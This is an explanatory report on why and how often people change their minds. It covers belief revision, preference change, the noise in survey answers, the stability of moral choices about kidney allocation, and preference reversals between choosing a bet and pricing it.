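# Why people change their minds, and why human judgement is hard to model

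## What it means to change one's mind

A person changes their mind when they answer, choose, believe or value something differently from before, and the difference is more than chance variation. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied this under names such as attitude change, preference change and belief revision, mostly with little contact between the fields. It now matters to people who build AI systems too, because many of those systems learn what people want from their choices, and a choice is a poor guide if the same person would choose differently a few days later.

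Nora, for example, ate sausage in the office canteen most days until March and now eats lentils. Her colleagues see only that her lunch has changed. Quite different events in her mind could have caused this, and to tell them apart we need four words that people use loosely in everyday speech.

### Belief, preference, value, decision

A belief is what a person takes to be true. Philosophers use the word more widely than ordinary speakers do, without implying doubt or long reflection. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who takes it to be true that there is a coffee mug on the desk believes it. Beliefs can also come in degrees, and many formal models put a person's confidence on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In the standard picture, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, action takes both a belief and a desire.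 For example, a man walks to the fridge because he wants a beer and thinks there is one in it.

A preference is one person's ranking of one option over another. Nora, for example, ranks lentils over sausage. She may have no ranking between two dishes she has never heard of, and people form many of their preferences only when someone asks. Where a number is useful, this report gives each option a subjective value, and the person prefers the option with the higher value. A preference here is a state of mind that can cause a choice. Some economists use the word only as shorthand for behaviour, but then "she orders lentils because she prefers them" would restate that Nora orders lentils without explaining why.

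A value is a general standard, such as fairness, health or security, by which a person ranks many options. Nora's preference concerns two dishes, while a value like "do not cause needless suffering" applies to lunch, shoes and what to do about mice in the attic. Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, argued that families pass on values more effectively than preferences, and that values arouse stronger emotion.

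A decision is a commitment to one option, through action or words. It can differ from a preference, as when Nora prefers the lentils but takes the sausage out of habit.

### One changed lunch, several possible causes

A crude formula helps to separate the possibilities. Suppose the subjective value of a dish is a weighted sum:

v(dish) = w(taste) × taste + w(health) × health + w(price) × cheapness + ...

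In each product, the weight w is how much a criterion matters to Nora, and the second factor is how well she believes the dish meets it. Hardly anyone calculates such a sum when choosing food in a canteen, but it shows that a change of mind can come from a change in either the weights or the beliefs.

New information changes the beliefs but not the weights. When Nora reads that processed meat raises the risk of bowel cancer, she lowers her estimate of how healthy sausage is, and her preference changes even though she cares about the same things as before. Leaflets, documentaries and lectures about meat mostly try to change minds this way, and on average they achieve very little. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, pooled 112 interventions from randomised trials with about 87,000 participants. Most of the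 interventions tried to persuade people on health, environmental or animal-welfare grounds. Consumption fell by 0.07 standard deviations. If amounts eaten follow a bell curve, about 53% of the people who did not get the message ate more than the average person who did, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. After a correction for journals favouring positive results, the estimate dropped to 0.01, which is hard to tell from zero. Five of the studies reported effects above 0.5, but they had no method in common. The trials measured what people ate, so they don't show how many people changed their beliefs but kept eating as before.

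Nora may instead have known all the relevant facts for years and come to weigh them differently. People who eat differently do weigh things differently. According to *Comparing meat abstainers with avid meat eaters and committed meat reducers*, abstainers put animal welfare first when they choose food, while avid meat eaters put affordability first. The abstainers still rated every motive on the list, including affordability, as important to some degree. This kind of comparison can't show anyone's weights changing, because it compares different people.

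A person may also start to weigh a consideration that played no part in their judgement before. Rozin and his co-authors used the term moralization for cases where something morally neutral becomes a matter of right and wrong. For the first study in *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (2019), Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues surveyed students at the start, middle and end of a compulsory psychology course whose professor kept returning to animal suffering. In total, 611 students answered at least once. Among those who answered every time, 48 increasingly came to see meat-eating as a moral issue, 40 had seen it that way from the start and 47 hardly changed their view. Guilt, disgust and similar emotions at the thought of eating meat predicted the shift, and so, independently, did a felt connection between meat and moral principles the student already held. Students who found meat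 tastier moralized less. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers noted that some students may have told the professor what he wanted to hear.

A feeling can change someone's mind for an afternoon. Nora comes off a rough ferry crossing, the smell of frying turns her stomach, and she takes the lentils. Her beliefs and standards haven't changed, but sausage has a lower subjective value for her until about dinner time. It seems right to count this as a brief change of mind.

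Some variation in what a person answers or chooses is noise, meaning that nothing they believe or value has changed. One meatless lunch is therefore very weak evidence that someone has become vegetarian. *A US‐Based Epidemiological Analysis Reveals Large Discordance* covers 15,489 participants in a national survey, of whom 2.2% called themselves vegetarian, but 14.3% reported no meat or fish when interviewers asked what they had eaten over 24 hours. Even if every self-described vegetarian was among those 14.3%, more than four in five of that group did not call themselves vegetarian. Some of them will have had a reason that day, so not all of this is noise in the strict sense, but anyone who took each meatless day as a sign of conversion would be wrong most of the time.

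People sometimes change their behaviour because their circumstances have changed, while their preferences stay the same. In a large Chinese health study, 69% of participants who were vegetarian at the outset reported eating meat at a later survey, whereas in most of the British studies in the same consortium more than about 70% of vegetarians were still vegetarian. The Chinese participants' incomes had risen between the surveys. *Methods and participant characteristics in the Cancer Risk in Vegetarians Consortium* suggests that many of them had gone without meat because they could not afford it, in which case they may have preferred to eat meat all along.

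Real cases mix these causes. *Reducing meat consumption*, a German survey, gave a list of six motives to 2,438 people who at least sometimes avoid meat on purpose. They ticked three on average, with 87% choosing health, 78% climate and environment, and 69% animal welfare. If asked why she stopped, Nora would probably give a similar list, with no way to tell which motive made her stop.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable and the same for everybody, and that apparent changes of taste come from changes in people's information and circumstances. If they are right, the list of causes is much too long. In their account of fashion, people always want social distinction, and only the clothes that confer it change. Nora's change can be explained the same way, since she may always have wanted to be a decent person and has now found out what decency requires.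 Looking for such explanations is useful, because it is easy to say "her values changed" about any puzzling behaviour. But we can explain almost any change as new information if we describe the options finely enough, and this means assuming hidden wants that nobody has observed. Heroin, illness and growing up also act on the brain directly, and it would be odd if they altered only what people know. Information can also change tastes other than through inference. For example, a letter announcing a death can leave an outgoing person with no taste for company, even though it contains no facts about socialising.

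### Why facts alone do not settle a decision

Two people can agree on every fact about a sausage and still order different lunches. A person who chooses lentils because the sausage came from a pig that suffered is relying on a standard by which suffering counts against a dish. In this sense every decision, even a trivial one, depends on values.

Values also affect which facts a person looks for and how much proof they require. Someone indifferent to pigs has little reason to find out how pigs live. Suppose Nora will give up sausage if the chance that it harms her, multiplied by the badness of the harm, exceeds the pleasure she would lose. If she counts the harm as ten times as bad as the loss, she will give it up when the chance is above 10%. A colleague who uses the same rule but counts the harm as only twice as bad needs a chance above 50%. They could read the same article, believe it to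 the same degree and still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough, without either of them making a mistake.

What people want can also change what they accept as true. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment and found that people who learned that an animal would become food credited it with less of a mind. The effect was modest but precisely estimated, at 0.30 standard deviations (95% interval 0.24 to 0.37), compared with 0.40 in the original. The researchers interpret this as motivated denial, because eating an animal is more comfortable if you believe it can't think. *Why and When Beliefs Change* (2022) puts the general idea in economic terms. Holding a belief has payoffs, such as comfort or material gain, and only some of them depend on the belief being accurate. People would then change a belief when its payoffs shift, which can happen without new evidence.

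### From half a second to half a lifetime

The quickest changes of mind happen during a movement. A hand reaching for one of two targets can switch to the other in well under a second. People also notice their own errors without being told. According to *Decision Making*, a commentary in the journal *eLife*, people may reverse a choice when their confidence in it is low enough. The leading account of how this works is evidence accumulation, in which noisy support for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold.

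Moods last hours, while the students in the moralization study shifted over a semester. *Stable yet malleable* (Ubiali, 2025), a London doctoral thesis, reports that feedback on people's choices between gambles altered their appetite for risk for up to six months. The change carried over to gambles for snacks but not for things like mugs. False feedback changed weak preferences but not strong ones. Values mostly take years to change, and decades across a whole society. Rozin and his co-authors gave the example of smoking in America, which went from a habit to something closer to a vice.

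One mechanism may not cover this whole range, so a theory that fits the swerving hand still needs to be tested on the vegetarian.

### The logistic choice rule

Researchers who want to separate change from noise need a model of what noise looks like. The commonest is the logistic choice rule, which gives the probability that a person picks option A over option B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vA − vB)/s))

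Here vA and vB are the subjective values of the two options, and s is the amount of noise. The rule follows from assuming that each time Nora chooses, a random disturbance raises or lowers the subjective value of each dish, and she takes the dish with the higher value at that moment. The formula is exact if the disturbances follow the extreme-value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped.

Suppose that before March sausage is worth 5 to Nora, lentils are worth 4, and the noise s is 1. Then P(sausage) = 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. In a hundred lunches she takes sausage about 73 times and lentils 27 times, without ever changing her mind. Two of those lunches picked at random differ 39% of the time. With half the noise (s = 0.5) she takes sausage 88% of the time, and with twice the noise (s = 2) she takes it 62% of the time.

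Now suppose Nora takes lentils five days running. If her subjective values are still 5 and 4, the chance of that is 0.27 to the fifth power, about 0.14%. If they have swapped, it is about 21%. A single lentil lunch is less than 3 times as likely if her values have swapped, but five in a row are nearly 150 times as likely. Studies that put the same question to people repeatedly are therefore much better at telling real change from chance than studies that ask twice.

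That calculation assumes that subjective values stay fixed while the choices are recorded, and that the noise on Tuesday is independent of the noise on Monday. Real lunches often violate the second assumption, because a bad mood can last all week or the canteen can run out of sausage. For longer menus, the standard extension also assumes that adding a third dish leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Because the formula depends only on the ratio (vA − vB)/s, we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has mild preferences and little noise or strong preferences and a lot of noise.

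### Prediction and explanation

A supermarket with Nora's loyalty-card records can forecast next week's basket fairly well by assuming it will look like last week's. This method predicts her purchases without explaining them. It fails in the week she gives up meat, which is the only week of interest here, and it gives no indication of whether a price cut would lead her to buy it again. People just as often make the opposite mistake of explaining every change afterwards with a story that would have fit equally well if the change hadn't happened.

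An explanation of why people change their minds should identify a cause that, if altered, would alter the outcome. It should also predict who will change their mind and when, and it should hold outside the task on which it was developed. It need not predict perfectly, because noise in people's choices limits how well anyone can predict them. Even a theorist who knew Nora's subjective values and her s exactly would predict only about 73 of her hundred lunches correctly.

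The cause of a change is the hardest part to establish, because people also change during a study for reasons unrelated to it. *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, a randomised trial at a French university, found that students who pledged to cut down on meat were still eating less of it three months after the challenge, but students on the waiting list, who had made no pledge, had cut down by the same amount. Without this control group, the pledge would have looked like a lasting success.

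The moralization study largely meets these standards, but not fully. Students' feelings about eating meat in one survey predicted how much they moralized it in the next, about six weeks later, while gender, age and ethnicity did not predict who would change. But the study did not assign those feelings at random, so guilt may have been an early sign that a student's values were already changing, not the cause of the change. Feinberg and colleagues also expect the same process to apply to any issue, but all three of their studies are about meat.

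## How often people answer the same question differently

People sometimes answer the same question differently even when their preferences haven't changed, because of response noise. To measure how often people really change their minds, researchers must first estimate how much variation noise alone would produce. They also need a common way to count changes, which they often lack.

### Two ways of counting

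Suppose a man picks option A over option B with a fixed probability of 0.9. If a researcher asks him a hundred times, he departs from his usual answer about ten times. If the researcher asks him only twice, his two answers differ when he picks A and then B (0.9 × 0.1) or B and then A (0.1 × 0.9), which adds up to a probability of 18%. One study could therefore report that 10% of answers changed and another that 18% did, even though the man's preference was the same in both.

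If p is the probability of giving the usual answer, the two measures are 1 − p and 2p(1 − p). Someone who answers by tossing a coin scores 50% on both.

When each person answers a question only a few times, the first measure makes the most erratic people look more consistent than they are. Researchers don't know a person's usual answer beforehand, so they use whichever answer the person gave more often. If someone answered a yes-or-no question six times by tossing a coin, on average about 66% of their answers would match the more common one. They would seem to depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time, rather than 50%.

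### Telling noise from change

Suppose a woman picks A with probability 0.9 for a week, changes her mind over the weekend, and picks A with probability 0.1 the next week. Over the two weeks she picks A half the time, as would someone tossing a coin, so we can't distinguish them by counting their answers. We can distinguish them by comparing answers within and between weeks. Two of her answers differ 18% of the time if they come from the same week and 82% of the time if they come from different weeks. For the coin-tosser, both figures are 50%.

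Noise can make answers differ over any interval, however short, but lasting change shows up only between answers given before and after it. One answer from each of two dates is therefore not enough to separate systematic change from random fluctuation, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) pointed out.

Political surveys seldom interview the same person more than three or four times, so survey researchers apply the same idea to correlations across many people. A correlation of 1 between two interviews means that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first answers are no guide to the second. Let R be the reliability of the answers, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between people. Let s be the correlation between people's true opinions at one interview and the next. If R is the same each time and opinions drift at a steady rate,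 then

correlation of interviews 1 and 2 = R × s

correlation of interviews 1 and 3 = R × s × s

Dividing the second correlation by the first gives s. If the correlations are 0.40 and 0.32, s is 0.8 and R is 0.5, so opinions moved and the answers were also noisy. If both correlations are 0.40, s is 1, so nobody's opinion moved relative to anyone else's and all the instability is noise.

This method can't show where the noise comes from. People may have clear opinions that a badly worded question fails to capture, or they may have no opinion and make up an answer. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about which explanation is right.

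### Do voters lack opinions, or are the questions bad?

The argument over how often people change their answers began with interviews of the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), found that on a typical policy question only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Party loyalty was far more stable than opinions on any policy. People also gave more consistent answers about school desegregation and jobs than about foreign aid, which was more remote from their lives.

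The correlations between 1956 and 1960 were about as high as those between neighbouring interviews so, by the reasoning above, hardly anyone's opinion was drifting. Converse proposed that the public consists of two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answers at random. He tested this on the question of whether government or private enterprise should provide things like housing and electrical power. If he was right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must belong to the random group, so their second answer should not help predict their third. The data matched the model almost perfectly. Other questions fitted less well, and Converse supposed that a small third group had genuinely changed their minds on those, though he admitted he had no strict test for this.

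The model implies, oddly, that many people who never change their answer have no opinion. If 65% of people take the same side twice, then about 30% have fixed opinions and 70% answer at random, with each side equally likely, because 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. A quarter of the random group, or 17.5% of the public, will give the same answer three times running by chance. They would make up more than a third of everyone who gave the same answer all three times, and the 30% with fixed opinions would make up the rest.

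Answers from people without an opinion became known as non-attitudes, and separate evidence suggests they are common. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute, describes an experiment in which interviewers asked Americans how liberal or conservative they were. The share who answered "don't know" was 4.7% when interviewers did not mention that option and 22.4% when they did. In an older survey in Illinois, most people who did not know a basic fact about an issue still expressed an opinion on it.

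Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same interviews and attributed the inconsistency to the questions. A voter with a settled opinion may interpret a vague question differently in 1956 and 1958, and so answer it differently. When Achen estimated this error and corrected for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. He also found that the errors varied little between types of voter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that some people have real opinions and the rest have none. Later work confirmed that the form of a question matters. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 survey questions and found that those with more answer options tended to be more reliable.

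Converse had expected the objection that question wording makes answers unstable. He picked out people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and their answers on that issue were much steadier, approaching the stability of party loyalty. They had heard the same wording as everyone else, so the wording alone could not explain the instability. Achen's correction can't refute Converse, because it counts all random variation as error in the question, including variation from people making up their answers.

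Freeder, Lenz and Turney found a better test in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*. Averaging the answers to several questions on one subject cancels much of the noise in any single question, so if bad questions were the main problem, the average should be stable for everybody. The researchers took four economic questions that the same 475 Americans had answered in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between the two years rose from 0.43 for single questions to 0.61 for the average of all four, so Achen was right that single questions make opinions look less stable than they are. The researchers then grouped people by whether they could say which presidential candidate stood further left on each question. The correlation for the average was 0.88 among those who got all four right in both years, and 0.36 among those who got none right.

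General political knowledge made much less difference, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.67, which may be why earlier researchers who grouped people that way found so little difference in stability. People who care about an issue may find out which candidates agree with them, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.36 does not show that learning the candidates' positions stabilises opinions. Correlations also tend to be higher in groups whose members' opinions differ more, though Freeder and colleagues got similar results with other measures of stability. They estimate that only 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. That is closer to Converse's view than to Achen's, but dividing people into those with fixed opinions and those who answer at random is too crude, since people who placed the candidates correctly on three of the four questions had a correlation of 0.79.

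### Who should get the kidney?

People seem more likely to have a view on who should live than on who should own power stations. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed volunteers pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Volunteers did up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each. Six pairs recurred across sessions, with the patients swapped between left and right and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

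The researchers ran this twice, and analysed the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who answered at least half the questions. In the second study, which gives the clearer picture, people stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed on the right patient. On three controversial pairs, they departed from it 12–14% of the time. The abstract's figure for controversial pairs is 10–18% across both studies, but the results for individual pairs with real disagreement range from 10% to 14%. Because these rates count departures from a person's usual answer, two answers from the same person would differ more often than that. If everyone departed 14% of the time, they would differ 24% of the time.

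People varied a great deal in how consistent they were. Some split their answers to a controversial pair evenly and others answered it the same way every time, but only 5 of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Carelessness does not seem to explain why people answer the same question differently. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Leaving out their fastest answers did not make the rest more consistent. They also took longer when they chose differently from usual. On one pair, for instance, they took 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1.

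Close calls explain more of the inconsistency. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature, then added up the weighted features to score each patient, much like the sum for Nora's lunches. People were less consistent when the two patients' scores were closer (on the controversial pairs, the correlation between score gap and consistency was 0.43). The logistic choice rule predicts this pattern for someone whose preferences are fixed. Under that rule, a departure rate of 14% corresponds to a gap in subjective value of about 1.8 times the noise, and a rate of 1% to a gap of about 4.6 times, so a person could show both rates in the same session without changing their mind.

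Boerstler and colleagues then tested whether people used the same rule from one session to the next. They trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and checked how often two models of the same person would choose the same patient. On average, the models agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some disagreement was inevitable, because 60 answers are too few to determine a person's rule exactly. To account for this, the researchers simulated people who followed one rule with perfect consistency, and the models of those people agreed on about 88% of pairs. They took the gap as evidence that real people change their rule between sessions. This evidence is weak, because noise in the answers would also lower agreement, even if a person's rule stayed the same.

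Models of two different people agreed on about 74% of pairs, about six percentage points less than two models of the same person. This gap understates how consistent people are, because the researchers built each same-person model from only one session but used all of a person's sessions for the models that compared strangers. Models built on less data disagree more.

The kidney results resemble an earlier finding by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who studied sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can kill a few people to save more. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8–20% of participants in that study switched between approving of the sacrifice and rejecting it. The two ranges are less alike than they look, because this one counts people who switched, while the kidney range counts answers that differed from the usual one.

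### Simplifying, drifting and wavering

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, they analysed the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. Only 132 completed all five. Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, with each patient now described by eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The easiest of these six had seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other, while the hardest had four favouring each.

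For each repeated pair, the researchers measured response stability:

response stability = times the person chose their usual patient / times the pair appeared

Average response instability, which is 1 minus this, ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and was higher for pairs with more trade-offs. People who spread their weight over many features were also less consistent. Keswani and his co-authors conclude that the instability is not just random noise, because it depends on how people think. But random noise affects close calls most, so greater instability on harder choices is not evidence against it. Noisy answers can also make a simple rule look complicated, because the statistical model fits stray choices by giving some weight to every feature.

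Their second measure, model stability, compares the models fitted to two sessions over 10,000 random pairs of patients:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Noise also lowers this figure. But if people had fixed rules and constant noise, sessions a week apart would agree as well as sessions two days apart. They agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between model stability and the time between sessions. This is a faint sign of lasting change, as one might expect over about eight days.

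The researchers split people at the median on each measure. People whose answers were consistent (196 of the 404) tended to simplify their rule as the sessions went on, relying increasingly on the feature they cared about most. The researchers tracked this with the entropy of the weights, which is 0 for someone who uses only one feature and about 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally. Among the 147 people who were stable on both measures, entropy fell from session to session, with a correlation of −0.23. Such a person might start by balancing waiting time, dependants and criminal record against years of life gained, and end up looking mostly at the years.

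Another 55 people gave inconsistent answers, but the models of their sessions stayed similar. They used many features throughout, so they seem to have followed a steady but complicated rule with a lot of noise. The remaining 153 also gave inconsistent answers, and the weights in their models changed a lot between sessions. They answered faster than the 55, too, and this pattern fits people who vary at random. Keswani and his co-authors report that the total movement in these weights correlated with session number at 0.74, but a running total can only go up, so much of that correlation is automatic. Some of these people may have been revising what they thought important, but their choices alone can't show which ones.

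We also can't tell from their choices why people in the first group simplified. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient. The reason matters when deciding which changes an AI system should respect.

Instability also made people harder to predict. A small neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The difference was only 5 points with a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but that model did worse for every group. Some of the extra error is unavoidable because no model can predict random variation in a person's answers, and developers who train AI systems on the ratings of inconsistent people face the same limit. The networks for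 people unstable on both measures also mostly got worse when predicting sessions further from the one they were trained on. Changing preferences or more careless answers in later sessions would cause this decline, but a constant level of noise would not.

### How willing people are to take risks

How stable people's attitudes to risk appear can depend heavily on how they are measured. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues published a study in which 1,507 adults completed 39 measures of risk-taking, and 109 of them came back after six months. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, while others had them gamble for real money. A general tendency that the researchers extracted from the self-reports was highly stable over the six months. Behaviour in the gambling tasks was much less stable and only weakly related to the self-reports. A recent meta-analysis of 358 measures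 by Alexandra Bagaïni, Rui Mata and colleagues also found that self-reports were more stable than behavioural tasks, though this varied with people's age and the kind of risk. Different measures again agreed poorly with each other.

People's scores on a gambling task can correlate weakly between two sessions even if their appetite for risk hasn't changed. Reliability is the variance of real differences between people divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. If the noise variance is 1 and the real differences have a variance of 3, the correlation between sessions is 0.75. If the real differences have a variance of only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.33, even though each person is just as consistent. A gambling task also samples only a few minutes of choices, whereas people who describe their own appetite for risk draw on years of them.

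Stable self-reports need the same caution, because people may remember what they said last time, or still see themselves as daring after they have stopped behaving that way. And since the measures agree so poorly, a stable score on one of them does not show that a person has a single appetite for risk across all their gambles.

### How far fixed preferences can explain the results

Someone who believes that preferences are stable can explain much of this evidence. In the kidney studies, people almost never departed from their usual choice in clear cases. When they did waver, they found the options nearly equal, so the choice mattered little to them. In Converse's interviews, opinions were no further from their starting point after four years than after two. Fixed preferences and a constant amount of noise would produce all of these results. Because this theory is simple, those who claim that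 people keep changing their minds ought to show what it cannot explain.

They can point to the slow drift between sessions and to the people who simplified their rule. Both effects are small, but the studies lasted only days, and a change such as becoming vegetarian would probably take most people longer than a week. Only a third of the people who passed the attention checks stayed for three or more sessions, and they may well be more consistent than those who left. Better evidence would come from comparing how often people's answers to the same pair differ within one session, when they have had only minutes to change their minds, with how often they differ several days apart. The stability scores in the second Boerstler study and in Keswani and colleagues combine the two.

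The theory explains Converse's voters less well. It can describe a voter who answers as if by tossing a coin as having a fixed preference that values both sides equally, but this implies that he has weighed them, when he may never have thought about the issue. The theory also takes the noise in people's answers as given, while Zaller and Feldman tried to explain it. They proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind when the interviewer asks.

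## How preferences are put together when a question is asked

Psychologists who study choice had reached an idea similar to the one Zaller and Feldman applied to political surveys. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, described the view, which had spread over the previous two decades, that people often construct a preference when asked for one instead of reporting one they already had. The form of the question would then push answers in a predictable direction, so the resulting variation would not be response noise. People who care a great deal about a subject can also construct their preferences this way, so a constructed preference is not the same as a non-attitude.

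Suppose Nora gives sausage 8 out of 10 for taste and 3 for health, and lentils 5 for taste and 7 for health. She usually gives taste 60% of the weight and health 40%, so sausage scores 6.0, lentils score 5.8, and she chooses sausage. One day the canteen prints "healthy lunches" at the top of the menu. The heading draws her attention to health, so she weights the two equally. Lentils now score 6.0 and sausage 5.5, so she chooses lentils, although she has learned nothing new about either dish.

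Someone who believes in stable preferences would say that Nora's real weights are 60 and 40 and that the heading briefly shifted them. A constructivist would ask why the weights she used without the heading should count as the real ones. A single lunch can't settle this, so researchers look for two ways of asking that ought to be equivalent and check whether people rank the options the same way under both. In decision theory, the requirement that the rankings match is called procedure invariance.

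### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The best-known failure of procedure invariance involves two kinds of bet, a likely bet that usually wins a little and a long shot that occasionally wins a lot. Their expected values, meaning the average payoff over many plays, are almost the same:

likely bet (99% chance to win $4, 1% chance to lose $1): 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95

long shot (33% chance to win $16, 67% chance to lose $2): 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94

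In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students pairs like this and asked which bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, the students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had picked the likely bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then asked more for the long shot. When they had picked the long shot, they asked more for the likely bet only 6% of the time. The students were not indifferent between the bets, since they rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, whether or not they went on to reverse them.

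Response noise would produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what it could do on its own. Suppose that each time a student has one true ranking, which favours the likely bet with probability p. Suppose also that students sometimes report the wrong bet, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Then, whatever the two error rates are,

p × (1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

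Here a is the share of cases in which students chose the likely bet and priced it higher (0.085), b the share in which they chose the likely bet but priced the long shot higher (0.425), c the share with the opposite reversal (0.031), and d the share in which they chose the long shot and priced it higher (0.459). The right-hand side comes to about 0.29, but p × (1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. No value of p fit the results of two further experiments either.

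This rules out simple noise in which errors flip the order of the two prices equally often in both directions. Real pricing errors may be more common in one direction, because a sensible price for the likely bet can't go above $4, while one for the long shot can go up to $16. Someone who named prices at random between each bet's worst and best outcome would price the long shot higher 81% of the time. Collins and James (2015) accordingly explain the reversals by combining random choice with the effect of the response mode, the form an answer has to take (a choice, a price, a rating).

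Random errors can't fully explain every participant's answers, though. In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel and went through all the choices and prices three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet and bought the bet at that offer if it was at least as high as the student's price. A student who overstated his price therefore risked missing a sale he would have welcomed. When students' final choice was the likely bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the likely bet all three times but always put a higher price on the long shot. He priced the likely bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

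The researchers then tried to talk 11 of the students out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only when they saw how their answers could lose them points. With the prices above, for example, a student would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the likely bet because he prefers that one, and sell the likely bet for 400, ending up with no bet and 150 points fewer. The experimenter could repeat this for as long as the student had points. The last two students understood the problem but still insisted that their choices and their prices both expressed how they felt.

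Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this by proposing that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. The likely bet needs hardly any adjustment and the long shot needs a lot, so the long shot ends up overpriced. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. Their second experiment, in which students said what they would pay to play, supports this. Across 49 pairs of bets, the more the long shot's prize exceeded the other prize, the more students offered a higher price for it (a correlation of 0.55), but the difference in prizes was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses strongly affected choices but did not affect prices.

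### The economists' attempt to get rid of it

Much of economics depends on people having a single ranking of two simple bets. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that preference reversal would not survive a proper experiment, and published the result in 1979 as *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They listed thirteen possible explanations for the effect, including weak incentives, confusion and bargaining habits. The last was that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, who have a reputation for deceiving their participants.

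Their experiments ruled out most of the list, but the reversals remained. Among students who chose the likely bet, 56% priced the long shot higher when nothing depended on their answers, and 70% did so when they played for real money. But the students who played for money also chose the likely bet less often, and reversals made up about the same share of all pairs in both groups, 27% without money and 25% with it. The safer conclusion is that money did not reduce the reversals, although people often cite the rise from 56% to 70% as evidence that it made them more common.

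In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with customers of a Las Vegas casino and found the same reversals, including for bets that lose money on average. This suggests that the reversals don't happen just because students are bad at gambling.

### Frames and decoys

A framing effect occurs when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. For instance, most people think better of a medical treatment when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

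Adding a decoy to a list of options can change which of the others people choose. Suppose people are evenly split between a flat 10 minutes from work at £1,200 a month and one 30 minutes away at £900. A letting agent adds a third flat, 35 minutes away at £950. Hardly anyone wants it, because the £900 flat is nearer and cheaper, but adding it tends to make more people choose the £900 flat. The logistic choice rule can't produce this shift, because it leaves the odds between the first two flats unchanged. This attraction effect is more fragile than preference reversals. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or tasted them instead of reading numbers in a table.

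People also tend to pick the middle of three options, which is called the compromise effect. Sela and Simonson, in *The feeling of preference*, weakened this effect by giving people cues that made them feel they had a preference, without supplying one. These people chose an extreme option more often, and neither greater certainty nor the recall of an old preference could explain the change. If the researchers are right, people can choose an extreme option because they feel they know what they want, even when they have no underlying preference.

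### How the answer might be built

These findings show that the form of a question affects the answer, but they don't explain how people arrive at an answer. Three accounts of this process have been especially influential.

One explanation, proposed by Slovic, Griffin and Tversky in *Compatibility Effects*, is that people give a feature more weight when it resembles the answer they have to give. A price is an amount of money, so the money a bet might pay counts for more in pricing than in choosing. If this is right, preference reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. They were rarer when the researchers offered prizes such as cinema passes, though they did not vanish.

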